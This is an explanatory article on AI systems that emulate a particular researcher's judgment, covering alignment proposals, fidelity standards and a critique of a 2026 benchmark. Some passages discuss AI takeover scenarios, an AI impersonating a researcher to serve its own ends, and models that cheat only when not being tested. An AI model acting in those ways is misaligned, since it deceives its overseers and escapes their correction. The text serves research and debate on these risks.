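# Emulated Researchers on Problems the Original Never Worked On

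## What is an emulated researcher?

An emulated researcher is an AI system that someone has prompted or trained to imitate one person's research thinking. That person is called the original. The record is everything the original has written, said or done that went into the system, including papers, blog posts, talks and sometimes private notes. A user might ask the emulation which experiment to run next, or what is wrong with a new proposal, and hope for the answer the original would have given. Most of the interest comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, though people have built emulations of scientists in many disciplines.

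Fidelity is how closely the emulation's answers and choices match the original's. It covers research judgment as well as prose style. Researchers differ over which problems deserve a year of work, which methods to trust and which results look suspicious. Users usually want the original's judgment on these questions, so an emulation that matched only the original's style would be of little use.

An emulated researcher is usually a language model that predicts what a particular researcher would write, and making one doesn't involve scanning a brain. The model has only the products of the person's thinking and must infer the rest. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth treats this as radically different from an uploaded mind, which would go on thinking in a simulated environment.

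### How a model comes to imitate a person

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of documents, which produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this training gives the model an ability to imitate people. They gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required it to keep track of what each of them wanted and knew. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama likewise requires some model of Obama.

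In post-training, developers then train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues describe this as selecting and refining one of the many characters the base model can produce, though they are unsure how complete that account is. This helpful, even-toned assistant persona is the default in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who asks a chat assistant to be a particular scientist is asking it to play a second character on top of the first.

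There are two ways to get the second character, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts material about the person into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own writings, which changes the model itself. A passage Willison collected in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”* compares text in the prompt to the notes a student brings to an open-book exam, and in that comparison fine-tuning is closer to having studied for the exam.

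Prompts of this kind can be elaborate. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model reads several papers by one researcher and notes the researcher's basic assumptions, ways of framing a problem, style of argument, favourite terms, and the methods they avoid or criticise. A second step merges these notes into a single instruction that begins "You are a researcher who...". Its stated purpose is to make a model write exactly like the author, so it covers both judgment and phrasing, and phrasing is much easier to copy.

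*MirrorMind* (2025) builds a separate agent for each scientist. It stores the scientist's papers in searchable pieces, summarizes how their interests changed from period to period, maps the concepts they use, and describes how they reason. When it gets a question, the system loads the description of the scientist's reasoning, finds the relevant period, retrieves passages from it, and gives all of this to the language model.

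The builders tested this on 200 randomly chosen authors with 30 to 60 publications each. The model had to pick the paper each author wrote next from ten candidates. Qwen3-14B, a small model, was right 49% of the time with the full memory. It scored between 38% and 47% with other memory systems that used the same papers, and 37% with no memory system. Guessing would score 10%, so most of the improvement over chance did not come from the memory. The test is also an indirect measure of how an emulated researcher would handle new problems, because a scientist's next paper tends to continue the last one, and recognising a paper among ten is easier than thinking of it.

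Fine-tuning has mostly attracted hobbyists so far. In *I fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on my blog*, Nottingham reports that she liked the results, though this is her impression and not a measurement. Willison points to an older case, in which Izzy Miller trained a model on seven years of group chat with five college friends so that it could continue the conversation without them.

### Why alignment researchers want one

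The simplest proposal is Project MIRI as a Service, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment. Ideally, the project would upload the institute's researchers, with their consent, and run thousands of copies at high speed. Because nobody can do that, the proposal suggests fine-tuning the best available language model on everything a person has ever written and accepting the result as an incomplete but useful replica, then building a better one when a better model appears.

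Some of the uses the author lists hardly require emulating a particular person. For example, any good assistant can summarise a technical paper for newspaper readers. Others depend entirely on the person, such as asking the replica how your simple solution to alignment could go terribly wrong. The author's draft starter prompt, however, doesn't describe a particular person. It tells the model to imagine being the world's top alignment expert, and gives it a set of opinions, a reading list and a background in security.

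Proposals like this come from a worry about time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, thinks that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work in a short period, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Software can run faster than a person and in many copies at once. Another argument, which johnswentworth considers pretty good before he raises his doubts, is that simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have done, and may finish sooner. That argument depends entirely on fidelity, because a copy that differs from the original in some unnoticed way could do much worse.

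Carlsmith adds a reason to emulate a particular person rather than just build a capable machine. People can judge research by examining it or by what they know of the process that produced it. Examination works well where experiments or proofs settle the matter, but some alignment research has neither, so reviewers can only think about it and argue. Suppose, he writes, that training an AI on enough of the output of a top researcher called Bob gave a system that people could trust to act like Bob even where they could not check its work. Developers would then have a fast path to automated research at the level of top human experts. He calls it "a very open question" whether this can succeed, because nobody can train on Bob's thoughts directly and Bob's output is limited. But he thinks researchers could learn a lot about it by testing how such systems behave.

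*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* aims to fix the shortage of records of Bob's thoughts. It proposes that researchers start now to save version histories of their documents and code, and to record their screens, keystrokes, meetings, and a running spoken commentary as they work. A published paper leaves out the abandoned drafts and the reasons for abandoning them, which would show much of a person's judgment. The proposal acknowledges that some of this recording may be too distracting to be worth it.

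Research also takes months, so a useful emulation has to do more than answer single questions. In an agent run, a model works in a loop. It writes code or a search query, software executes it, the result goes into the context window, and the model chooses the next step. The window eventually fills up, and the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary that the agent continues from.

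In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, the post's author sketches a way to extend a short emulation to decades of work, using Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as the example. Developers would first create an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. That simulation would build one good for six months, the next would build one good for twelve, and so on. Each simulation would have to cope with only a small change from what came before. Another commenter objected that many three-month copies cannot in general do what one person does in six months, because some thinking has to be done in sequence. The post's author later said that the scheme was meant to make the disagreement concrete and that real progress would probably take another route. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, has a different doubt. He thinks that a machine able to play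 him successfully would have to be a mind that reflects on itself, and that it would become dangerous.

### Where the record stops

An emulated researcher is useful for questions the original researcher never addressed, since a search will find the papers that answer the others. The unaddressed questions are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the cases the model was trained on and, here, unlike anything in the researcher's record. This difficulty comes from the purpose of the emulation, so better engineering of the same kind does not remove it.

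Tamsin Roe, an invented researcher, has written twenty papers on reward hacking, in which a system in training finds a way to score well without doing the task. Someone asks her emulation whether it is worth spending two years on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, which Roe has never written about. Her papers show that she likes tiny experiments that produce a failure on demand, distrusts averages over large benchmarks, and has twice dropped a method when a simpler one did as well. From this, a reader could infer that she would love the new subject because it allows small, clean experiments, or that she would think it a waste of two years because simple tests of behaviour already catch most of the cheating. Both answers are consistent with her papers, and the emulation could give either one in her usual style, so the style doesn't show which answer Roe herself would give.

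Builders who need only the published work can avoid this problem. *DeepConnect* (2026) is a tool for finding collaborators in other fields, and it lets a user rehearse a conversation with a simulated candidate before writing to the real one. It gives the language model GPT-5.1 the candidate's name, fields and the abstracts of all their papers, and instructs it to stick to those publications and acknowledge when a topic lies outside them. This rule is sensible for a rehearsal, but an emulated researcher that followed it would decline the questions it was built to answer, because they are about problems the original never worked on. Similarly, johnswentworth remarks that his own future posts would be worth having only for what he has not yet worked out.

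Emulated researchers differ from the automated research agents that AI companies now run, which don't imitate a particular person. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train a known fault out of a smaller model. Each agent is the developer's ordinary assistant with tools attached, and it succeeds if it raises a benchmark score, whether or not any particular person would have chosen the same method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier version with nine copies of Claude, in which Anthropic had to give each copy a slightly different prompt to stop them all from pursuing nearly identical ideas.

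### Four ways to lose the person

That tendency to converge is a problem for emulations too. Where a researcher's record doesn't cover a question, a model will most likely fill the gap with what people in the field usually think, which is regression to consensus. When Chen and colleagues had their agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, 98% of the methods the agents proposed followed a single approach from the literature. That did little harm when the goal was a high score, but an emulation of Roe that converged this way would present the average specialist's opinion of deception detection as hers.

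Post-training has made an agreeable, balanced character the model's default, and this affects both how an emulated researcher talks and what she concludes. If the real Roe would have called the project a waste of time, her emulation may instead list considerations on both sides and end with some encouragement. That answer is not obviously wrong, and a user who has never met Roe has no reason to doubt it.

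Knowledge that Roe lacks is harder to recognise as a fault in the emulation. The underlying model was trained on far more than Roe has read, including work in fields she never touched and papers published after her last one. It may settle the question with a neuroscience result she has never heard of. That answer could well be better than Roe's own, but someone who wanted the emulation because they trusted her judgment would not be getting her judgment.

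The remaining danger, accumulated error, grows with the length of the run. An emulation that works for days reads its own earlier output alongside the record, and compaction can turn a passing remark into a settled premise. If the emulation is slightly more enthusiastic about a method on the first day than Roe would have been, the summary may keep the enthusiasm but lose the hesitation, and the second day's plans will rest on that enthusiasm. The proposal for the three-month scheme addresses the same objection, that errors would compound from one simulated Yudkowsky to the next. It suggests that faithful copies would watch for such errors, perhaps as a varied population whose members notice one another's lapses, but leaves open whether they could.

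## What would count as faithful on a problem the person never faced?

When someone asks Tamsin Roe's emulation about the two-year project on detecting deception, whether its answer is faithful depends on what the answer should match. There are several possible standards, and the same answer can meet one and fail another.

Suppose the real Roe, if asked today, would turn down the two-year project and offer to spend a month on one comparison instead. She would train a small model to cheat on demand, then check whether a detector that reads its internal activity catches any cheating that a plain test of behaviour misses.

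The strictest standard requires the same output, so the emulation passes only if it also declines the two years and proposes the one-month comparison. This is easy to score when a question has a few fixed options, but hard otherwise, because two descriptions of the same experiment rarely match word for word and somebody has to decide which differences matter. The standard also assumes that Roe would give only one answer, when she might have given the project six months if she had just read a good paper about detectors.

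A tester can allow for this by asking for the same spread of possible outputs. If Roe would decline on nine mornings out of ten, the emulation should decline in about nine runs out of ten. But the spread can match even when the individual choices don't. If Roe rejects seven of every ten proposals she sees, an emulation that rejects seven out of ten at random matches her rejection rate without reflecting her judgment about which ones to reject. Something similar happens in survey data. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, re-scored a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the spread of its predictions on a typical question from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of the variance it could explain by predicting how particular people differ on particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

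A looser standard requires only the same research judgment and lets the details differ. It is probably the one most users care about. An emulation that declined the two years and proposed some other small, clean experiment would pass. But if most of the field would also decline, a model could match Roe here with no information about her.

Requiring the emulation to share the original's reasoning catches some of these cases. Suppose the emulation declines a project because tools for reading a model's internal activity are immature, and Roe declines it because she suspects a simpler test would do as well. They agree until someone tells them that a reliable tool came out last week. The emulation now recommends the project, but Roe still wants to see the tool beat the simpler test. An explanation in Roe's style is weak evidence that the emulation shares her reasoning, since a model can write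 one for an answer it reached in some other way. Changing the question and seeing which answers change is a better check.

All of these comparisons need a judge who knows Roe. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (*Individual Turing Test*, 2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages, and asked people to rank the imitations' replies alongside the volunteer's real ones. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile ranked one of the imitations significantly above the volunteer. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first. The imitations ran on a small model and the questions were about films and city life, so the size of the gap may not carry over to research. Still, readers who know Roe only from her papers are more like the strangers than the friends.

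### When the emulation's answer is better

The remaining standard is whether the original would endorse the answer on reflection. Suppose the emulation recommends giving the project a year because a test of behaviour cannot catch a model that cheats only when nobody is testing it. Roe had not thought of that, and she resists the answer for an afternoon before agreeing. It is better than the answer she would have given, but its verdict and reasons are different, and it fails every standard except endorsement.

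Endorsement has the opposite weakness. Roe would have agreed just as readily if a stranger had made the point, so her agreement doesn't show that the emulation resembles her. She might also agree with something merely persuasive. Blind review, in which she judges answers without knowing which are her own, partly addresses this.

I think the right standard depends on whether anybody can check the answer. If a user can run the one-month comparison, the answer can be judged on its quality, and resemblance to the original hardly matters. Carlsmith's case for emulating Bob concerns work that nobody can check, so users can't tell whether a departure from Bob's judgment improves on it or ruins it. Those users need the emulation to match Bob's judgment and reasoning, with his endorsement as a supplement if he is around to give it.

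They would get Bob's faults too. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. That worry applies to an emulation of Bob run as a thousand fast copies.

### When the imitator is less able than the person

Resemblance also goes wrong when the machine cannot do what the person does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, works through a case of this in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital from his AI control blog. He first defines a person "in the AI's situation" as someone operating the machine by remote control, so that both have the same kinds of output available. For Roe, this would mean typing into the emulation's window and using its tools.

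In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot learning to copy the person can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also drop them in a way nearly indistinguishable from the person's failures. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that stacks slowly never matches the person, while a robot that always drops the blocks matches in 5% of trials. The robot that always fails is therefore the best imitation under several natural definitions, including the highest chance of doing the same thing as the person and the greatest difficulty in telling the two apart.

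Something similar could happen to an emulated researcher. Roe usually finds her clean experiment through a kind of hunch that the model doesn't have. The model could find one by listing two hundred candidates and running small pilots, which she has never done. It could also write a convincing page in which Roe sees no clean experiment and sets the problem aside, as she occasionally does. Training that rewards only resemblance to Roe would favour writing that page over running the search.

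Christiano thinks the sensible fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. That moves the target from resemblance toward approval. To avoid some of the problems with maximisation, he proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person should work in a way the machine can copy. He describes a three-player game. Hugh, a person, always completes the task, and within that limit tries to look like Arthur, a machine. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and Eva, another machine, tries to tell them apart. If the game goes well, Arthur learns to do the task by a method that both can use.

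Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it can be much weaker than either one's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to move. Roe could take part by replacing her hunches with explicit pilot experiments, scored on paper. The emulation would then be faithful to Roe working that way, and she may be a worse researcher when she does. The game also requires Roe to do the tasks, so it helps on a new problem only if the habits Arthur learned carry over.

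### Scoring against the person and against the field

Whichever standard a tester picks, a raw match rate needs two other numbers beside it. Suppose Roe makes 100 yes-or-no choices about unfamiliar projects, then faces the same 100 a month later. She repeats her choice 80% of the time, which is her self-agreement ceiling. Her emulation matches her 64% of the time. The ratio is 64/80, or 0.80, which sounds as though the emulation has captured most of her.

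Now put the same choices to a typical colleague who is not imitating anyone. The colleague matches Roe 60% of the time, which is the field baseline. Only the 20 points between 60 and 80 are personal to Roe, and the emulation has gained 4 of them:

(64 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.2

So the emulation captured a fifth of what is personal to her. A score of 0 would mean it did no better than the colleague, and a negative score would mean it did worse. With only 100 questions, the estimate of a fifth is uncertain, because each match rate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,300 questions, and few researchers would answer that many twice.

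The best-known use of the ratio comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, put each transcript into a language model's prompt, and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour. The agents' answers matched those of the people they simulated 68.85% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the published ratio of 0.85. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interviews closed about half the gap between 0.71 and 1.

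Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulated versions of these people were about 88% as accurate as the human retest. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation and found that a harder baseline, which ignores the person and predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question, was more accurate than the simulated people.

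| Test | Emulation | Baseline | Self-agreement | Ratio | After baseline correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe (invented) | 64 | 60 (colleague) | 80 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Park and colleagues | 68.85 | about 58 (demographics only) | 81.25 | 0.85 | about 0.5 |
| Ahn and colleagues, on Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 (average answer) | 81.63 | 0.89 | about −0.5 |

The comparison in the last row is a little unfair to the language model, which was not given other people's answers to those questions. It still seems the right comparison for an emulated researcher, because a user can usually learn what the field thinks by asking a few colleagues.

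Ahn and colleagues also separated two ways a person can differ from the average. One is a general tendency to give higher or lower answers to most questions, as Roe might be more sceptical than her colleagues about most things. The other is a difference on particular questions, as she might be unusually keen on one topic and unusually cold about another. In Twin-2K-500, differences on particular questions accounted for about 8.5 times as much stable variation as general tendencies. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies and a tenth of the particular differences. An emulation with the same pattern would get Roe's scepticism partly right but would be poor at predicting which projects she would make an exception for.

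They also ran a check that would be easy to reuse, scoring each person's predictions against a different person in the same study. The share of individual variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing, so the model had learned something specific to each person, though not much. A tester could likewise score Roe's emulation against her colleagues, and if it matched them as well as it matched her, it would not be an emulation of Roe.

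An emulation can beat the ceiling, because Roe's first answer is a noisy guide to what she thinks. Suppose she leans one way on each choice and follows her leaning 89% of the time. Two of her answers to the same choice would both follow the leaning or both go against it about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), so the ceiling is about 80%. An emulation that always gave her leaning would match her first answer 89% of the time. One that reproduced her spread exactly, lapses included, would match it only about 80% of the time. Ranking these emulations by how often they match her answers therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how well they reproduce her spread.

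### Roe today, or Roe after a year on the problem

So far "Roe" has meant the person who would answer today, after perhaps an hour's thought. A year of work on deception detection would change her. She would have run dozens of experiments and argued with people who build detectors, and might have reversed her view of the subject.

If the question is what to try first, the emulation should match Roe as she is today, and a tester can ask her. If the emulation is supposed to do the year's work itself, it ought to change as she would have changed. Nobody can question that later Roe unless the real one spends the year on the problem, and even then her year could have gone differently, since a surprising result in March could have changed her approach by June. A tester can make a smaller comparison by showing Roe and her emulation the same unexpected result and checking whether they revise the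 plan in the same direction. A retest after two weeks or a month provides almost no evidence about how she responds to news, because she has learned little in between.

The record has the same problem in reverse, since it mixes several past versions of Roe. As Guo and colleagues gave their strongest imitation more of the volunteer's message history, working back from the most recent year, its replies became more similar to the real ones until the history covered about eight years. Beyond that, the scores levelled off and slipped slightly. The scores measured overlap in wording for a single person, so this only hints that old material can describe a person who has since changed.

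### Predicting future posts and simulating the person

One way to emulate the later researcher is to prompt a model for what she will write in the future. johnswentworth gives the example of prompting for one of his own posts from 2050. The model would continue that prompt with whatever would most probably follow in the actual world. An uploaded copy of him would instead work for decades in a stable environment, regardless of what happened outside.

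These differ because of what the model might infer about 2050. If it generalises badly, it will repeat things he has already written. If it generalises very well, and AI really is on course to take over before 2050, it will predict the takeover. The most probable author of a 2050 post under his name is then an AI pretending to be him and writing whatever serves its own ends. So the model has to generalise beyond the existing record, but not too far. He says nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

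He measures the general limit in bits, where each bit is a halving of probability. If a model estimates that humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, humanity needs 5 bits of help, because 2⁵ = 32. A chance of one in a million needs about 20. He claims that imitating people can safely supply only a small number of bits, so it works best when the situation is already fairly good.

Suppose engineers could alter the model internally so that it assumed no takeover would happen, though he considers this well beyond current methods. If the chance of avoiding takeover was one in a million, it would most likely be avoided through a freak event such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and hardly any of those worlds contain researchers calmly doing research. The engineers would therefore have to specify the world they wanted in detail. The more bits that takes, the further the model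 has to generalise from anything it has seen.

Some commenters thought a better prompt would be enough. Since plenty of fiction is set in worlds unlike ours, they suggested asking for a post by someone who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. He replied that people in our world wrote that fiction, so a model trained on it would produce what somebody here imagines such a researcher would write, when the goal was to get what the researcher would actually write. The training data covers many years, so a model might learn how writing changes over time and extend the trend, but the data contains no writing from a world that is safe from AI takeover. One commenter still expected enough prompting to get close, and the exchange ended there.

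His reply applies to Roe after her year, though perhaps less strongly. Her emulation may produce what a reader of her papers imagines she would conclude. But the record shows what she thought before and after earlier projects, including the two in which she dropped a method, so the model has some examples of how work changes her mind.

Another commenter distinguished how unlikely a world is from how hard it is for the model to simulate. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable but easy to write about. One could choose weather that shifts turnout in key districts so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win, making a dangerous AI less likely in the predicted world. The risk is that the model treats the weather as evidence that someone arranged it. A comment illustrates this with ten coins lying heads up. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024 if nobody arranged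 them. If you had thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that someone had arranged them all heads up, seeing the coins should raise that to about 91%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point about prompts. Each added condition makes the described world less likely, and so makes it relatively more likely that a malign AI is behind the text, though there may still be a lot of room for conditions that help.

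The most practical reply was to ask the model only for near-term work. Thousands of copies running at once could generate ideas as present-day researchers would, criticise them, and pass the promising ones to people. One commenter would also repeatedly restart the simulated researcher at the same date, with written notes of earlier work. Much of this fits the original argument, because johnswentworth also thinks near dates are safer than distant ones. He calls imitation the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and would use it in an emergency, starting with the near future and reading the output before going further.

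I find the near-term version convincing as an answer to the impostor problem, because if we ask Roe's emulation about a proposal dated this week, the model has little reason to think that an AI from 2050 is writing. It helps less with generalisation, since Roe has still never worked on deception detection. It also relies on people to pick out the promising ideas. That is reasonable when they can run a one-month experiment to check, but much less so for the unverifiable judgments for which Carlsmith wanted a copy of Bob.

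## Do models carry a researcher's way of thinking over to a new topic?

Roe's emulation would be easier to test on deception detection if she had later worked on it herself. A tester could then give a model only her earlier papers and compare its proposals with her later work. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology ran this test on real researchers in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (March 2026), the most direct experiment on the question so far.

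The team collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers, most of them prominent, and sorted each person's papers by topic. The topic with the newest papers served as the test and the earlier topics as the record. A person's test papers were typically about two years newer than the rest.

### How the test works

Doctoral students prepared the papers of 100 researchers by hand, and software prepared those of the other 117. All the results come from the first 100, who have about 19 papers each.

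The students copied four passages from the introduction of each paper: the background, the motivation, the approach and the solution. In the test, a model receives the background of a paper on the newest topic and has to write the approach and the solution. According to the background of one paper, a good explanation fills gaps in the listener's knowledge, and nobody yet knows how well language models can teach other agents to reason. In the real paper, a strong model predicts which questions a weaker one will get wrong, and uses a limited number of explanations where they would help most.

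The team varied what else the prompt contained across five conditions. The first added nothing. Three others added two more papers as inspiration, taken from a randomly chosen other author, from the same author's earlier topics, or from the same author's other work on the test topic. The last revealed the real paper's motivation and core idea, leaving the model to fill in the details. Roe's emulation would be in the same position as the models that received only papers on the author's earlier topics.

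Three kinds of measure compare the model's answer with the original. Word overlap counts the words and phrases the answer shares with the original. For semantic match, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scores the answer from 1 to 5. A 3 means the same problem with a different method, a 4 means the same core idea, and a 5 means practically the same proposal.

GPT-5-nano also scores cognitive consistency from 1 to 5, across five dimensions: premise (how the person frames problems), strategy (which option they prefer when methods trade off), logic (how they argue from a difficulty to a proposal), keywords (their favourite terms), and taboos (the methods they reject). If Roe's emulation proposed averaging over a large benchmark, it should lose points on taboos. A competent answer that anyone in the field could have written gets a 3.

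### Own papers against no papers

The table gives the semantic scores for the four models in the main results, followed by the average of the five consistency scores.

| Model | No history | Another author's papers | Own earlier topics | Own work on test topic | Core idea leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic match | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.83 |
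| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.99 |
| Average consistency | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 | 4.03 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Models scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher on semantic match when given the author's own earlier papers than when given another author's papers. The team takes this as evidence that models can imitate an individual's behaviour to a considerable extent.

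The no-history column, which serves as the field baseline, makes that reading doubtful. All four models scored slightly higher with no papers than with the author's own earlier ones. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no papers, 3.62 with the author's own, and 3.49 with another author's, so the author's own papers only lowered its score less than another author's did.

Of the 19 models in the paper's appendix, 18 also had a lower semantic score with the author's earlier papers than without them, and GPT-3.5 tied. One of the 18 scores without those papers is probably a misprint, because it is higher than the same model's score with the core idea leaked. If its first digit is off by one, the model still scored lower with the earlier papers.

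Consistency barely changed either. In the four main models, the author's earlier papers raised the average by at most 0.05. The largest gain among all 19 models was 0.13, for GPT-3.5, which is much older than GPT-5.1. If more capable models were better at extracting a way of thinking from someone's papers, GPT-5.1 should have gained more than GPT-3.5.

Taboos, the methods an author rejects, were the exception. All 19 models got slightly better at avoiding them after reading the author's earlier papers. The average gain was 0.17 points, though GPT-5.1 gained only 0.02. Dislikes may be easier to pick up than other habits because researchers often use their introductions to criticise the methods they want to replace.

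Papers by the same author on the test topic helped much more, raising consistency by 0.33 on average over earlier topics. Roe has no such papers for her emulation to use. Some of the same-topic papers may also have come out after the test paper and built on it, which would give away part of the answer.

I would not put much weight on the consistency scores. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 when given no information about the person, even though the scoring guide reserves a 4 for answers that strongly capture the person's core ways of thinking. Most of that score must therefore come from something other than capturing how the person thinks.

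Part of it probably comes from how the team built the profile that GPT-5-nano scores against. A language model writes the profile by starting from the real test paper and looking for the five earlier papers that best show where its ideas came from. An answer can therefore look consistent with the person because it resembles the test paper, and a capable model may be able to write such an answer from the background alone. The procedure also assumes that the person carried a way of thinking over to the new topic, but some people may change how they work when they change subject.

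### What human raters found

Three senior doctoral students graded answers by GPT-5.1 and by Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the Qwen-3 in the table. For each model and condition, they graded one answer for each of 100 researchers. From lowest to highest, the grades were for answers unrelated to the researcher's thinking, simple imitation of earlier research, failed attempts to reproduce the researcher's thinking, and successful transfer of it.

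| Model and papers supplied | Unrelated | Simple imitation | Failed attempt | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, own earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, own work on test topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, own earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, own work on test topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

One of Qwen-3's answers to the teaching problem is an example of simple imitation. Its prompt included two earlier papers, the first on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and the second on grading students' short answers. Qwen-3 proposed building on the first paper's dataset, reusing its training method, and adding the word features from the second. It repeated the background's point about gaps in the listener's knowledge but had no plan for finding them. Its example of a helpful explanation was that a car did not start because it lacked fuel.

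GPT-5.1 came closer to transfer in the other published example, which concerns judging whether tweets are positive or negative. The earlier papers treated the web as a source of free training data. GPT-5.1 proposed using hashtags and emoji as free labels for the feelings in a tweet, which applies the same way of thinking to a new subject. The proposal differed from the real paper, though a reader might well call it a success. *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014) reported on a competition with 46 teams, which used new test sets that included sarcastic tweets.

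That example also seems to contain a data error. Sara Rosenthal is the paper's first author, but the prompt uses the earlier work of Preslav Nakov, the second author. The team had restricted the benchmark to first-author papers so that each would mainly reflect one person's ideas. One error among 100 researchers doesn't invalidate the benchmark, but the team printed only two examples, and this was one of them.

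The human grades are the paper's best evidence that transfer mostly fails, but they have gaps too. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged the 100 researchers from the researchers' papers, as the strangers did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 7%, so the differences between 0%, 1%, 2% and 4% mean little.

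More importantly, the raters did not grade the real papers blind alongside the models' answers. The test therefore has no estimate of the self-agreement ceiling, which here is how often the original's own next paper would have earned the top grade. If that rate were 90%, the models' 2% would be an almost complete failure. If it were 20%, the task would be close to impossible for anyone, and the models' 2% would be much weaker evidence against them.

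### Prompting and fine-tuning

The team also tried to improve the result, but only for the two 8B models. In one method, GPT-5.1 read two of the person's earlier introductions and estimated their personality on five standard traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, with instructions not to mention the research subject. Adding these scores to the prompt changed little. For example, Qwen-3's premise score rose from 3.51 to 3.58.

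A longer procedure did much better. The model starts from that personality-based draft, writes one or two queries about what the draft lacks compared with the author's known methods, and searches the author's earlier papers. It rewrites the draft around what it finds, then rewrites it again to fit a profile of the author. With this procedure, Qwen-3 scored 3.64 on semantic match and averaged 3.97 on consistency, compared with 3.33 and 3.56 when it simply received the author's earlier papers. The procedure's scores were about as high as those Qwen-3 got when given the author's own work on the test topic. Llama-3.1 improved less.

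This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the test favored the rewriting procedure. The profile has the same five headings as the consistency score, so the last rewrite is aimed at what GPT-5-nano will check. The rewriting prompt, unlike the ordinary prompt, also names the researcher, and a model may remember a good deal about a famous researcher from its training. Some of the improvement may come from redrafting, which could help any answer. The team did not check this by running the procedure with another author's papers and profile. Human raters did not grade these answers.

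Fine-tuning a separate model for each person achieved almost nothing. Qwen-3 scored 3.50 on premise afterwards, against 3.51 with no history and no fine-tuning. There may have been too little text to learn how somebody thinks, since the four passages from all of an average person's papers come to about 6,500 words, and the team had to hold some of those papers back for the test.

The team also trained one model on all the authors together, with a profile of the relevant person at the start of each example. This raised Qwen-3's word overlap from 23.08 to 27.16 (out of 100) but lowered its premise score from 3.51 to 2.71 and its logic score from 3.44 to 2.59. The team's explanation is that training on everyone averages away what is particular to each person, as predictors in general tend to do. Another possibility is that the model learned to write short passages that sound like introductions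 but contain fewer ideas for the judge to credit.

Word overlap is a poor guide in either case. In the tests that used the author's earlier papers, GPT-5.1 had the lowest word overlap of the 19 models but the highest semantic match, probably because its answers were far longer than the real passages.

### What the models were asked to do

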